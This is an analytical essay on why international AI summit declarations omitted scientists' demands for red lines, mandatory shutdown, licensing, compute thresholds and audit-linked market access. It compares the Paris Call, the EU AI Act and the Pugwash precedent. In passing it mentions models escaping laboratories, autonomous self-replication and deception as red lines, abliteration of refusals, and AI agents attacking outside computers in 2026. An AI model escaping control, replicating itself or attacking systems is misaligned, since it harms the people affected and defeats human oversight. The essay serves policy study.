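An auditor needs a standard, and governments have not agreed on one for AI. The Beijing red lines are a start, but an auditor would have to guess what words such as "unduly" and "substantially" mean. Goldberg explains in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* that agreement is also hard because governments, particularly those of developed and developing countries, disagree about what makes AI dangerous. Stokel-Walker (2026) describes in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* how Washington, Brussels and Beijing are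 pursuing openly competing visions of AI governance.

AI also has no equivalent of ICAO, and the United States, where many of the leading developers are based, does not want one. At the New Delhi summit, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that AI governance "must be local" and that the administration totally rejected global governance of AI (Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*).

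The threat of exclusion is weaker too. When Japan turned away new Thai flights, Japanese travellers could choose other airlines. If Europe turned away American models, European companies would lose some of the best models available. After the US order of June 2026, European leaders were trying to get more access. President Macron led G7 talks on bringing the most advanced models to "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). Europe has some leverage because American developers want European customers, but that leverage would be hard to use while European companies depend on the models.

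Finally, a model can reach its users over the internet, whereas an aircraft has to land at an airport and customs officers can stop a shipment of chemicals. A model may also do harm in a country where it was never sold, for example if it escaped from a laboratory. The Beijing signatories expected their market condition to prevent the development of systems that breach red lines, but a country with a large home market could accept exclusion from foreign markets and keep developing them.

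### What the summit texts offered instead

The summit text closest to a shutdown duty is in the commitments that the UK and Republic of Korea governments announced, in which companies pledged, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model. A company that kept this pledge would presumably stop offering a model whose risks had become intolerable, but it would not have to find or destroy copies held by others.

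Under a less noticed provision of the same text, the companies' thresholds should "align with relevant international agreements" that their home governments have joined. If governments had agreed on red lines, the 16 companies would already have promised to take account of them. No such agreement existed, so the provision had little effect.

Governments did not promise in any of the four declarations to order a company to stop, to keep the ability to do so, or to act against a country with weak rules. The 2025 Paris statement addressed markets only by urging against "market concentration", according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). The shutdown demand counts as weakened rather than absent because of the companies' promise. The demands for a condition on market access and an audit of countries are absent.

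### The Global Call and the American answer

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2025, came closest to renewing both demands, because it asks for an enforceable agreement by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent figures have signed it, including Hinton and four former Ditchley conveners (Bengio, Yao, Russell and Zhang). The organisers suggest a treaty to set the rules, national governments to license advanced systems and punish violations, and an international body to verify compliance. They do not propose making market access conditional on an audit.

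The organisers' plan for 2026 is milder than the call. By the end of the year, they hoped for either a General Assembly resolution inviting treaty negotiations or a statement by willing ministers to launch them. They had also hoped that governments would endorse initial red lines in New Delhi, but the declaration there relied on voluntary measures.

The United States took the opposite position the same week. Kratsios told a UN debate that the country rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI", Axios (2025) reported. He was speaking about UN governance in general, not replying directly to the call. The United States alone pushed back at the launch of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. But other countries' support for cooperation did not commit them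 to any red line.

Positions had changed only slightly a year later. In September 2026, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for international red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). At the Security Council that month, China's ambassador asked for emergency response mechanisms, while the United States again opposed a global regulator, according to *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026).

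The deadline now looks out of reach. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres was still asking governments to "begin discussions" on a framework for managing AI risk, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he wanted them to finish it within a year, with independent oversight. The next session of the Global Dialogue is in May 2027.

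### The Paris Call and European law

Governments did sign a text that includes shutdown, the Paris Call, on 9 November 2026, at a meeting that Macron hosted separately from the summit series. In the text, reproduced in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers promise a way to pause or shut down operations "within their control", including while they are training a model or using it only in-house. The signatories include nine governments, among them France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, among them Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI.

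Covering internal use is an advance, because a model can do damage before its release. But the developers promise only to have the mechanism, without specifying when they must use it. The words "within their control" exclude copies that other people have downloaded. The signatories acknowledge the risk of "abliteration", a technique for removing a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, but also want to preserve the benefits of open weights.

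The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a lead organiser of the Global Call, said the Paris Call lacked teeth (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026). The Paris Call contains no shared risk limits, and the United States, China, Google and Meta were not among its first signatories. The French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or sanctions (Libnanews, *International security of the AI*, 2026).

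The AI Act has more force within the EU. Under Article 93, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and it can fine a developer that refuses. This law comes closest to either demand because it ties a developer's access to a large market to its conduct. It does not require anyone to switch off the model in other countries.

| Text | What triggers a shutdown | What has to stop | Who decides |
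|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley statement | Crossing a red line | The system and all its copies | Not stated |
| Seoul company commitments | Risks above the company's own threshold | Development or deployment | The company |
| EU AI Act | A finding that the measure is necessary | Supply of the model in the EU | The European Commission |
| Paris Call | Not stated | Operations within the developer's control | Not stated |

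Macron has since gone further, arguing in a video message to the Barbados summit that agreeing to the principles of the Paris Call should be a condition for access to markets. He said that 18 heads of state and government had signed the call, according to dpa-AFX. His proposal revives part of the Beijing demand but includes no audit, so a signature might be enough to gain access. The principles also contain no red lines, so a company could sign, keep its market access and still decide for itself when to shut a model down.

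## Why the demands dropped out of the declarations

Each summit had a different main host, and none of the declarations contains the demands as the scientists wrote them. The table compares features of the demands that might have discouraged governments from adopting them. The market access condition has its own row because it binds states, whereas a shutdown rule binds companies.

| Demand | Contains a number | Who is bound | Cost | Needs new law | Enforcer |
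|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third of AI R&D for safety | Yes | Leading developers, public funders | High | No | None named |
| Registration | No | Developers | Low | Yes | National regulators |
| Licensing | No | Developers of exceptionally capable models | High | Yes | National regulators |
| Liability | No | Developers and owners | High, but only after harm | Not necessarily | Courts |
| Compute threshold | Needs one, but the scientists gave none | Developers above the threshold | None by itself | Yes | Whoever enforces the duty it triggers |
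| Mandatory shutdown | No | Developers and anyone running a copy | High, but rare | Yes | Governments, by implication |
| Market access tied to an audit | No | States | High for a state that fails | Yes, probably a treaty | Other states |

Summit participants did take up four other ideas: a shared scientific report, public safety institutes, government testing of new models, and thresholds for severe risk. None came with a number, a new law or an enforcer, and the costs fell on the governments and companies that volunteered. The UK commissioned the scientific report, chaired by Bengio, a convener of the Ditchley meeting, and launched its own safety institute. Ministers reported in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that companies would support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of their next models, but nobody defined "appropriate".

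The demands differ most clearly from these four ideas in who decides how much a party has to do. Under the four ideas, which summits took up, each government or company decides for itself. The scientists' demands would instead set a fixed figure or give the decision to a regulator, a court or an auditor. No single column of the table separates the two groups. Only one demand contains a number, governments left out the spending share even though it needs no law and has no enforcer, and they reduced registration to an encouragement although it costs little.

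### How officials write a declaration

The host government drafts the text and sends it to the other governments. Officials in each capital check it, ask for changes and advise their leaders whether to accept it. A government that dislikes the result can decline to endorse it, so the host may have to choose between a stronger text and more endorsements.

According to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), the European Commission told member states on 19 November 2024 that it intended to endorse the Paris summit's statements, which would be non-binding. On 2 December, the Council authorised the Commission to negotiate. National officials discussed drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025 and sent written comments. The Commission submitted the final version on 4 February.

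The member states then voted in writing. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that the vote closed on the evening of 6 February, four days before the summit opened, and that every delegation voted in favour. Only Italy added a statement, which left open whether it would join a platform for public-interest AI.

The text changed slightly even after that. In the version the Council circulated on 7 February, participants in the AI Action Summit had "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". In the published statement, they only "take notes of efforts and discussions" in international forums. The paragraph on safety is identical in both. So late changes were possible, but the change to the governance wording weakened the text. The Council papers do not show who asked for it.

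The New Delhi text was settled earlier. A revised draft of 10 February 2026, the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), differs from the final declaration only in spelling, punctuation and minor grammar. Leaders met on 19 February. According to *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026), observers expected the declaration the next day, but it came out late on 21 February. Since the wording had not changed, the organisers were probably waiting for signatures.

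None of these drafts contains any of the five demands. If anyone had proposed them, they had been dropped at least six days before the Paris summit and nine days before the leaders met in New Delhi. The January drafts of the Paris statement might show whether they were ever included.

This timetable casts doubt on the scientists' choice of publication dates. The Ditchley statement and the *Science* version of the consensus paper each came out the day before a summit. That timing is good for press coverage, but if officials cleared the Bletchley and Seoul texts at a similar pace, it was too late to change the wording. The UK government had published its five objectives for Bletchley on 4 September 2023, eight weeks before the Ditchley statement.

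Late publication explains little about why the later summits' declarations left out the demands. The consensus paper had circulated as a preprint for seven months before Seoul. The Venice statement came out more than two months before the Commission first wrote to member states about the Paris summit, which gave officials enough time to use it.

### The American and British refusals in Paris

The United States and the United Kingdom both declined to sign the Paris statement, although it contained none of the demands. Twycross (2025), a British minister, wrote to another member of the House of Lords that the government agreed with much of the text but had wanted more "practical clarity on global governance" and a fuller treatment of national security. Downing Street gave the same reasons on the day and denied that its decision was linked to the United States, according to LBC's *UK did not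 sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025).

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the UK government disagreed with, as quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The complaint about national security is particularly puzzling because a note at the top of the Paris statement limits it to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits", and the UK hosted the first of those summits.

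The American government gave no reasons for refusing to sign. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that he was not there to talk about AI safety, and RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* reports speculation that Washington also disliked the language on diversity and inclusivity. The Law Gazette reported that Vance warned against an "overly precautionary regulatory regime", and concluded that the two countries had refused for opposite reasons, the British because the statement was too vague and the Americans because they objected to regulation itself. If so, no redraft could have satisfied both. Adding the scientists' demands might have answered part of the British complaint but would almost certainly have hardened the American refusal.

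A year later both governments endorsed the New Delhi declaration from the AI Impact Summit, which makes the British explanation harder to accept. The declaration does not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "governance", so it offered even less clarity on global governance than the Paris statement. The British may have objected more to a vague passage on governance than to none at all, or they may have decided that refusing to endorse a second declaration would do them more harm than good.

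### Agreement among unlike governments

The most obvious explanation for the missing demands is that many governments had to agree on the text, and the change from Paris to New Delhi supports this. The number of countries endorsing the declaration rose from nearly sixty in Paris to 87, including the United States, in New Delhi a year later. The New Delhi declaration dropped the references to human rights, gender equality and a UN dialogue on AI governance, along with the words "inclusive" and "diversity".

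The endorsing countries also wanted different things. At Bletchley, participants discussed developing countries that have little access to AI but will still feel its effects. A government in that position may care more about cheap computing power than about limits on models it cannot build. Even when UN Secretary-General Guterres asked for an international framework on AI risk in November 2026, he said that countries could strengthen their national approaches without a "one-size-fits-all model", according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026).

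Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, attended the New Delhi summit and told Nolan that risks such as loss of control came up "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever" but were missing from the official outcome. This is one of the few accounts from participants of what was left out, though Brakel does not say that any government proposed a rule that others rejected.

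The need for agreement explains the missing market condition best, because a country that expected to fail the audit would have had to agree to its own penalty. Licensing and shutdown also require governments to accept limits on companies they may want to protect. The missing spending share is harder to explain this way, because most of the endorsing countries have no frontier developer, so a sentence urging leading companies to spend a third on safety would not have affected their own companies.

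Large numbers of signatories seem to be only part of the problem, since the ten countries and the EU at the leaders' session in Seoul, most of them close partners, adopted none of the five demands. The nine governments that signed the Paris Call in November 2026 went further on at least some points. The text published by Government.nl commits them to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with oversight by those authorities and independent evaluation.

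The Paris Call also comes closer to liability than any summit declaration. In it, policymakers recognise that legal frameworks should clarify "responsibilities and accountability in case of large-scale damages", including damage across borders, to protect those affected. Bengio and colleagues had suggested that regulators begin with such clarification. But the signatories don't say who should pay, and they want the clarification to give companies legal certainty too. They mention no spending share, register, licence or compute threshold.

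A small group could agree on more partly because it did not need the others' consent. Stanciuc reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting but that the United States did not sign. The text stayed open to new signatories, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), and more governments joined within two weeks. Still, the group's size may not be the main reason the text was stronger. The signatories met after a summer in which AI agents had attacked outside computers, and larger groups might also have agreed to more by then.

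### Hosts that preferred voluntary measures

A summit's host chooses the agenda and writes the first draft of the declaration. On 26 October 2023, five days before the Ditchley statement, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said that Britain would not rush to regulate. The next day, seven leading developers published safety policies at the government's encouragement. When the scientists asked for compulsory registration and audits, the UK had already arranged a voluntary alternative. In Seoul, the UK and South Korea extended this approach to sixteen companies.

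France widened the agenda for the Paris summit, for which the Council of the European Union lists five topics: AI for the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. In his closing speech, Macron supported cutting red tape but also argued that trustworthy AI requires regulation, according to DW. The text France produced does not mention the "more ambitious policies" that participants at Bletchley had promised to revisit. Each host sets its own priorities, so a promise to discuss something later has little effect unless the next host is also interested in it.

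India widened the agenda again, to seven themes. Analysts had said beforehand that such a broad focus made concrete commitments unlikely, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). The government also wanted investment, and its electronics minister expected more than $200 billion over two years. According to Nolan, it obtained voluntary promises from AI companies to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to improve testing in more languages. Russell called it "a good sign" that there were any commitments and hoped they would lead to binding agreements.

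The hosts' preferences explain well why the declarations left out demands that would have cost companies money, mainly licensing and the spending share. They do not explain why the Paris declaration left out compute thresholds, since France was already subject to the AI Act. The UK also listed the stronger proposals made at Bletchley in its own chair's summary, so it was not hiding them. Macron's position had also hardened by November 2026, when he proposed his condition on market access.

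### Companies in the room

Developers had many opportunities to influence these texts. Their chief executives met government leaders on the second day at Bletchley, and in Paris one AI company, Hugging Face, signed the statement. Developers also had a motive, since most of the demands would have cost them money or let an outsider stop their work.

The evidence that companies removed anything from the declarations is much weaker. The EU papers mention comments from national delegations but none from companies. Companies may have persuaded their own governments before any official circulated a draft. What happened to New York's audit clause shows that companies do try to influence the wording of AI rules. But New York's law carries fines, so they had more reason to fight over it than over a sentence in a declaration that no court could enforce.

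Lobbying does not explain all of the omissions. Not every company opposed the scientists, since OpenAI's Sam Altman had called for licensing before the scientists did. The part of the Ditchley spending demand that applied to governments would have cost developers nothing directly, yet governments left it out too. Governments themselves must therefore be part of the explanation.

### Rivalry between the United States and China

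The United States and China control roughly 90 percent of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to Nolan, and each worries that the other will gain an advantage. In Paris, Vance warned that partnering with cheap technology from authoritarian states means "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", DW reported. On the sidelines of the New Delhi summit, India joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance meant to secure chip supplies and counter Chinese AI.

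Rivalry between countries is a strong explanation for why the declarations left out audits of countries. Inspectors who check a country's AI rules would learn about its laboratories, and neither rival would want the other to influence the inspectors or decide on the penalty. The same suspicion makes it harder to agree on who may order a shutdown.

The summits provide a rough test of whether disagreement between the United States and China was the main obstacle. Both countries endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, but China endorsed none of the Seoul texts and the United States did not sign in Paris. If their disagreement had been the main obstacle, at least one of the later texts should have contained more of the demands than the Bletchley Declaration. The Seoul ministers made progress on risk thresholds, but none of the five demands made it into the texts.

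Rivalry can also affect a declaration when the rival is absent, because a government may refuse to burden its own developers with licences or a spending share while foreign competitors remain free of them. This would explain the Seoul result. It is a less convincing explanation for registration, because both countries had their own compulsory disclosure rules at the time of the Bletchley and Seoul summits, yet the declarations mention only voluntary disclosure.

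### Unsettled science and divided scientists

Governments at Bletchley said they wanted evidence first. According to the UK government, participants agreed that future decisions on AI safety "must be underpinned by appropriate evidence". All the countries present welcomed the plan for a scientific report. Sunak had asked in his October speech how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand.

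This is a reasonable explanation for the missing compute threshold and the slow progress on capability thresholds, since the Venice signatories themselves wanted more scientific consensus before fixing thresholds. It also helps explain the missing spending figure, which an official would have struggled to defend to a finance ministry without a calculation to support it.

Lack of evidence is a poor reason to leave out registration, though, because a register is a way of collecting evidence. Liability does not require certainty in advance either, because a court can decide after a harm has happened whether the developer should have foreseen it. The summit texts also did not become stronger as researchers learned more. More than two years after Bletchley, the governments in New Delhi still noted the importance of deepening their understanding of the "potential security aspects".

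Scientists also disagreed with each other. At Bletchley, participants debated whether open-source models helped or harmed safety and disagreed about which risks should come first. LeCun, a Turing Award winner like Bengio and Hinton, publicly opposed the campaign for strict regulation. Even the scientists who wanted strong rules listed different demands, and liability and the compute trigger each appear in only one of their texts.

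Disagreement among scientists therefore explains the omission of these two demands fairly well. It does not explain the omission of registration or the one-third spending share, which scientists requested repeatedly. If governments had mainly been waiting for scientists to agree, registration and the spending share should have been the most likely demands to appear in the declarations.

### A forum without legal force

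Most of the demands need legislation, which a summit cannot pass. The Commission described the Paris statements as non-binding in its first note to member states, three months before the summit. Endorsing a binding agreement would have required a slower procedure. Many participants at Bletchley also said that national frameworks could work together without being uniform. A minister who supported licensing could have left it out of a declaration and proposed it in parliament at home without contradicting themselves.

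This explanation fits the demands for registration, licensing, liability and shutdown. But governments can promise in a non-binding text to introduce a law, as they often do in climate and trade declarations. They could also have asked companies to voluntarily spend a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, which requires no law.

A non-binding agreement can contain a number, apply to a particular kind of company and cost it a great deal. In 1988 central banks and supervisors from about a dozen countries agreed in Basel that international banks should hold capital worth at least 8 percent of their assets, weighted by risk. Their committee had no legal authority, so governments wrote the figure into their own rules. Many of the Basel negotiators had the advantage of already supervising the banks concerned. Most of the governments at the AI summits had no comparable supervisor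 for frontier developers.

Leaving regulation to national law works only if national governments act. At Bletchley, governments expected each country to develop policies suited to its own circumstances. Less than two years later, Twycross wrote that British AI legislation "must fit within a broader global approach to AI security", which meant the British government was waiting for an international approach. Each position is sensible by itself, but together they can postpone a law indefinitely.

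The need for every endorser's consent and this mutual waiting together probably explain more of the omissions than anything else. They don't explain the omission of the spending share, which needed no law and would have cost most endorsers nothing. Perhaps no government ever proposed it, which would explain its absence even if nobody objected, though that would be hard to prove.

### Geneva in 2027

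The next summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). The Swiss government has chosen the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity, and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. Federal Councillor Albert Rosti wants to build on the New Delhi summit and set up stable processes for international dialogue. Such processes could make it less likely that each host starts again with its own agenda. None of the five demands is among Switzerland's announced aims, though they could fit under the second priority.

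Switzerland has also addressed the worry about companies by barring sponsors from influencing the summit's strategy, official agenda or political results, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The rule covers sponsorship of the event but does not stop companies from lobbying governments at home.

Some Swiss politicians want more from the Geneva summit than the official plan. Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of parliament, writes in Inside IT's *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen* that the summit should produce an international basis for dealing with extreme risks. He wants Geneva to become for AI what Basel is for banks, and an independent Swiss institute to test models, which manufacturers now largely check themselves. Members of every parliamentary group supported a motion for a more ambitious summit, and the government has recommended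 accepting it.

The scientists have time to send a proposal before officials settle the Geneva text. If the EU follows its Paris timetable, the Commission will write to member states at the end of March 2027 and national officials will begin discussing drafts in late May. A statement released on 20 June would again come too late.

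## What the omissions show about scientists' influence

The organisers of the first dialogue had a more modest aim than getting five measures into a declaration. Their announcement, *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), said the dialogue was meant to build a shared understanding of the risks, help "inform intergovernmental processes" and prepare for further cooperation. By that standard, a statement can succeed even if governments reject every measure in it. The omissions show that scientists did not determine the declarations' wording, but not whether scientists changed how governments think about AI, what countries later put into law, or which policies politicians are willing to discuss.

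### Describing the danger and choosing the remedy

One view is that scientists shape how governments describe a problem but have little say over what governments do about it. This view draws on the work of the political scientist Peter Haas, whose *Introduction* (1992) described epistemic communities, networks of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and knowledge that policymakers need. Members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy goal. For AI, the shared value might be that people should stay in control, the causal belief that more capable models are harder to control, the standard that certain tests show how capable a model is, and the policy goal that governments should regulate the most capable models.

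Haas expected these networks to matter most when governments are uncertain. Officials who do not understand a technical problem ask specialists to explain it, and the explanation affects what they think their country's interests are. If specialists in a rival country give their own government the same explanation, the two sides can negotiate from common assumptions. The specialists' influence then lasts mainly through the institutions they help create.

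In May 2023 Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of others signed a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Prime Minister Sunak responded publicly the next day and in June announced the Bletchley summit. At the summit in November, 28 countries accepted that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Scientists cannot take all the credit for this, because the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had also signed the statement.

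The scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley has also stayed in use after the enthusiasm of that summit faded. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, recommends the report's categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and systemic risks) as a framework for the renewed dialogue between the United States and China. This is the kind of lasting influence Haas described, but the recommendation comes from an academic centre and does not show that either government will use the framework.

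In Haas's account, however, experts propose specific policies and identify points for negotiation as well as describing problems. In his study of the ozone talks, he credits atmospheric scientists, and their allies in the US Environmental Protection Agency, with pressing for limits on particular chemicals. The missing AI demands are therefore a partial failure by his standards, and his conditions suggest why. AI researchers have no agreed method for measuring how dangerous a model is, and prominent colleagues such as Yann LeCun reject the diagnosis. Ozone negotiators could ask how much damage a given amount of a chemical would do, but a minister who asked the same about training compute would have got several answers.

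Disagreement among experts does not necessarily prevent them from influencing policy. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, found that the American experts who developed the idea of nuclear arms control belonged to several factions that shared common ground against their rivals. AI scientists likewise disagreed about licensing but agreed on registration, which governments still did not adopt.

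The theory is also hard to test fairly. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, criticised the research for concentrating on groups of scientists and on single cases. If scholars mostly choose cases where governments acted, they will learn little about how often experts' requests fail.

### Tracing words back to a dialogue

Scientists' influence on a declaration should leave some trace in its text, but similar wording is weak evidence of it. The strongest example is the phrase on self-replication that appears in both the Beijing statement and the Seoul ministers' text. OpenAI had published results of a test of GPT-4's ability to replicate autonomously in March 2023, before either text was written, so officials and scientists could have taken the idea from the same source.

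There is evidence that the Beijing statement reached the ministers' meeting. Brian Tse, chief executive of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety, told the ministers there that scientists had agreed on five red lines, including deception and autonomous replication. He also proposed protocols for responding when a model crosses a risk threshold, which might require human oversight "until proven safe". The ministers' text mentions autonomous replication but has no such protocols. Officials had probably settled most of the wording before he spoke, so his remarks show that ministers heard about the red lines but not that they acted on them.

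Shared sources also make it hard to credit the dialogues with ideas about regulation. In *International AI safety dialogues*, published the day the organisers released the Ditchley statement, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) suggested topics for such meetings. Their main plan combined licences for the largest training runs, safety tests before deployment, and tracking of computing clusters. They said it resembled proposals in two earlier papers by leading researchers. Fynn Heide had also helped to develop the Ditchley meeting, according to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, and later co-founded the Safe AI Forum. A law that resembles a dialogue statement may therefore come from papers the dialogue's organisers had read, rather than from the dialogue.

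Several scientists also had official roles. Bengio convened dialogues while he chaired the scientific report for governments, and Yao, Zhang, Russell and Hinton contributed to its 2026 edition. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who took part in the Beijing dialogue, has chaired an expert committee on AI governance for the Chinese government. If an official adopted one of their ideas, it could have come from a dialogue, the report or a private briefing, and the official may not remember which.

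Negotiators rarely publish their drafts, and there is little public record of the dialogues. Guest and colleagues advised organisers to keep who said what confidential and to consider withholding some participants' names. This helps people speak freely, particularly those whose governments might object, but it removes evidence historians would need.

*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, says that unofficial dialogues produced the Ditchley and Beijing statements and "have informed subsequent official (Track 1) negotiations". It does not say which negotiations, or what any government changed as a result.

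Their only citation for the claim is *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025), which compares more than 40 policy documents from US and Chinese governments and companies to find topics on which their positions already overlap. This is a sensible way to plan a meeting, but it cannot show that a negotiator took an idea from a dialogue. According to the summary, unofficial dialogues and official contacts increased at the same time, which does not show that either caused the other. The conference version, *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), says that unofficial dialogues "further advanced" cooperation. The lead author works at the Safe AI Forum, which organises such dialogues, so this is partly an organiser's view of its own work.

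The next sentence in the ITU report says that dialogues have focused on compute thresholds, model registration and risk evaluation, and cites a study by Guest and colleagues, which it dates to April 2025. But the study is dated 31 October 2023, before every dialogue except the first, and it mainly recommends what organisers should discuss.

ITU's claim may still be true if "informed" means only that a diplomat had read a statement before a meeting, which probably happened. But the citation does not establish even that, and Tse's transcript is better evidence of contact between a dialogue and ministers.

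### What governments already wanted

A sceptic would say the dialogues changed almost nothing and governments accepted only requests they had already decided to grant. The dates support this for Bletchley. The UK government's objectives for the summit included collaboration on safety research well before the Ditchley signatories asked for a network of research institutions. Sunak announced the British safety institute on 26 October. The declaration would probably have been much the same if the signatories had never met.

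Participants in unofficial dialogues see more value in them. The Brookings Institution's *From Geneva AI security and US China dialogue* (2026) credits them with "shaping policy discussions", because they can explore a subject before governments have fixed their positions. Brookings has run a dialogue with Tsinghua University for years, so it is well placed to judge how much influence such dialogues have, but it also has an interest in their being seen as influential.

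People who have negotiated for governments seem less hopeful about what such talks can deliver. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* polled veterans of official talks between the United States and China, and people working in unofficial ones, on twelve possible AI topics. The veterans rated only two topics as more than 50 percent feasible. The poll measures expectations, and the veterans' experience mostly predates the incidents of 2026. Still, the results suggest that a scientist can leave a dialogue with an agreement that officials would consider infeasible.

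The sceptical view is strongest about the dialogues' effect on the summit texts. It is weaker about scientists' influence in general, because it does not explain why governments wanted safety institutes and research networks. They wanted them partly because of the public warnings of early 2023. The view also rests mainly on British evidence. In Beijing, scientists presented their red lines to senior officials in person, and nobody outside the Chinese government knows what the officials did with them.

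### Influence through national law

Others argue that declarations are the wrong measure of scientists' influence. An idea may take years to pass from a scientific paper to a parliamentary committee and then into law, and national laws now contain versions of registration, audits and compute thresholds. On this view, no one can judge a statement's eventual effect from a summit held days later.

The laws do resemble the demands, but China's filing rules and the first American compute threshold both predate the Ditchley statement. California is a clearer example of academics influencing a law. After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and two other scholars for advice. His office later said that SB 53 built on the group's published report. No similar record links the dialogues to a national law. The California group was also working for the person who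 had to sign the bill, and the law it helped shape requires disclosure rather than a duty of care.

A theory of slow influence can also become impossible to disprove, since its supporters can always ask for more time. To be useful, it should predict which laws will cite the scientists' work in their preambles or committee reports, and by when. On present evidence, the theory is a good reason not to call the demands failures, but it doesn't justify crediting the dialogues with laws already passed.

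### The Pugwash conferences and the 1963 test ban

Supporters of scientists' dialogues often point to the Pugwash conferences. In 1955 Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called on scientists from East and West to meet and discuss nuclear weapons. According to New America's *To achieve global AI cooperation we need multidisciplinary dialogues*, 22 scientists from ten countries attended the first conference, in the Canadian village of Pugwash in 1957. Gardels writes that the conferences "proved influential" in several treaties, including the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, but he does not say how.

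In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition, signed by more than 9,000 scientists, for an international agreement to stop all nuclear tests. The treaty that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allowed underground tests as long as the debris stayed within the testing country's borders.

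The main technical obstacle was verification. Other countries could detect a test in the air from its radioactive debris, but a small underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph. Official experts from both sides met in Geneva in 1958 and designed a network of about 170 land stations. New data then suggested that the network would miss more explosions than the experts had thought. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. By early 1963 it was asking for seven inspections a year, and the Soviet Union was offering at most three. When the governments gave up on banning underground tests, their negotiators finished the treaty in less than two weeks.

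Pugwash scientists had tried to close this gap. At an unofficial conference in London in September 1962, American and Soviet participants proposed sealed automatic seismic stations, known as "black boxes", which would record tremors inside a country without foreign staff. The idea had reached a head of government about three months later, when Premier Khrushchev offered President Kennedy three such stations on Soviet territory that December. The stations do not appear in the treaty because it allowed underground tests, which made them unnecessary.

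Someone who read only the final treaty would therefore miss one of the clearest cases of influence by Pugwash scientists. The AI declarations could likewise leave out a proposal that changed a government's position during the talks but that governments dropped when they settled for less. Historians can tell the black-box story because they have letters between the leaders and records of the negotiations, but nobody has published comparable evidence for the AI demands.

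Scholars still disagree about how much the scientists mattered. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista gives them considerable credit, particularly on the Soviet side, where a few people with access to the leadership could change policy. The historian Lawrence Wittner puts more weight on the mass movement against nuclear weapons. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also frightened both leaders, who shared an interest in making it harder for other countries to build bombs. It is fair to say that scientists supplied ideas and contacts that leaders used once they wanted an agreement, but it is much harder to show that scientists made them want one.

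Pugwash also had the double-role problem. Jerome Wiesner attended a conference in Moscow in late 1960 and became Kennedy's science adviser weeks later. Guest and colleagues note that Soviet participants generally had closer links to their government than Americans did, and expect the same of Chinese participants in AI dialogues. If so, the dialogues may have influenced policy more in Beijing than in Washington, even though outsiders would find that influence easier to see in Washington.

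The partial treaty sharply reduced radioactive fallout, but it did not stop the development of new weapons. The United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before. Governments did not adopt a comprehensive ban until 1996, and it has still not entered into force. A demand that governments accept only in part can thus go unmet for decades, particularly when the accepted part removes the harm that most worries the public. Parents could read about radioactive strontium in their children's milk teeth, and underground tests in the desert gave them no comparable reason to worry.

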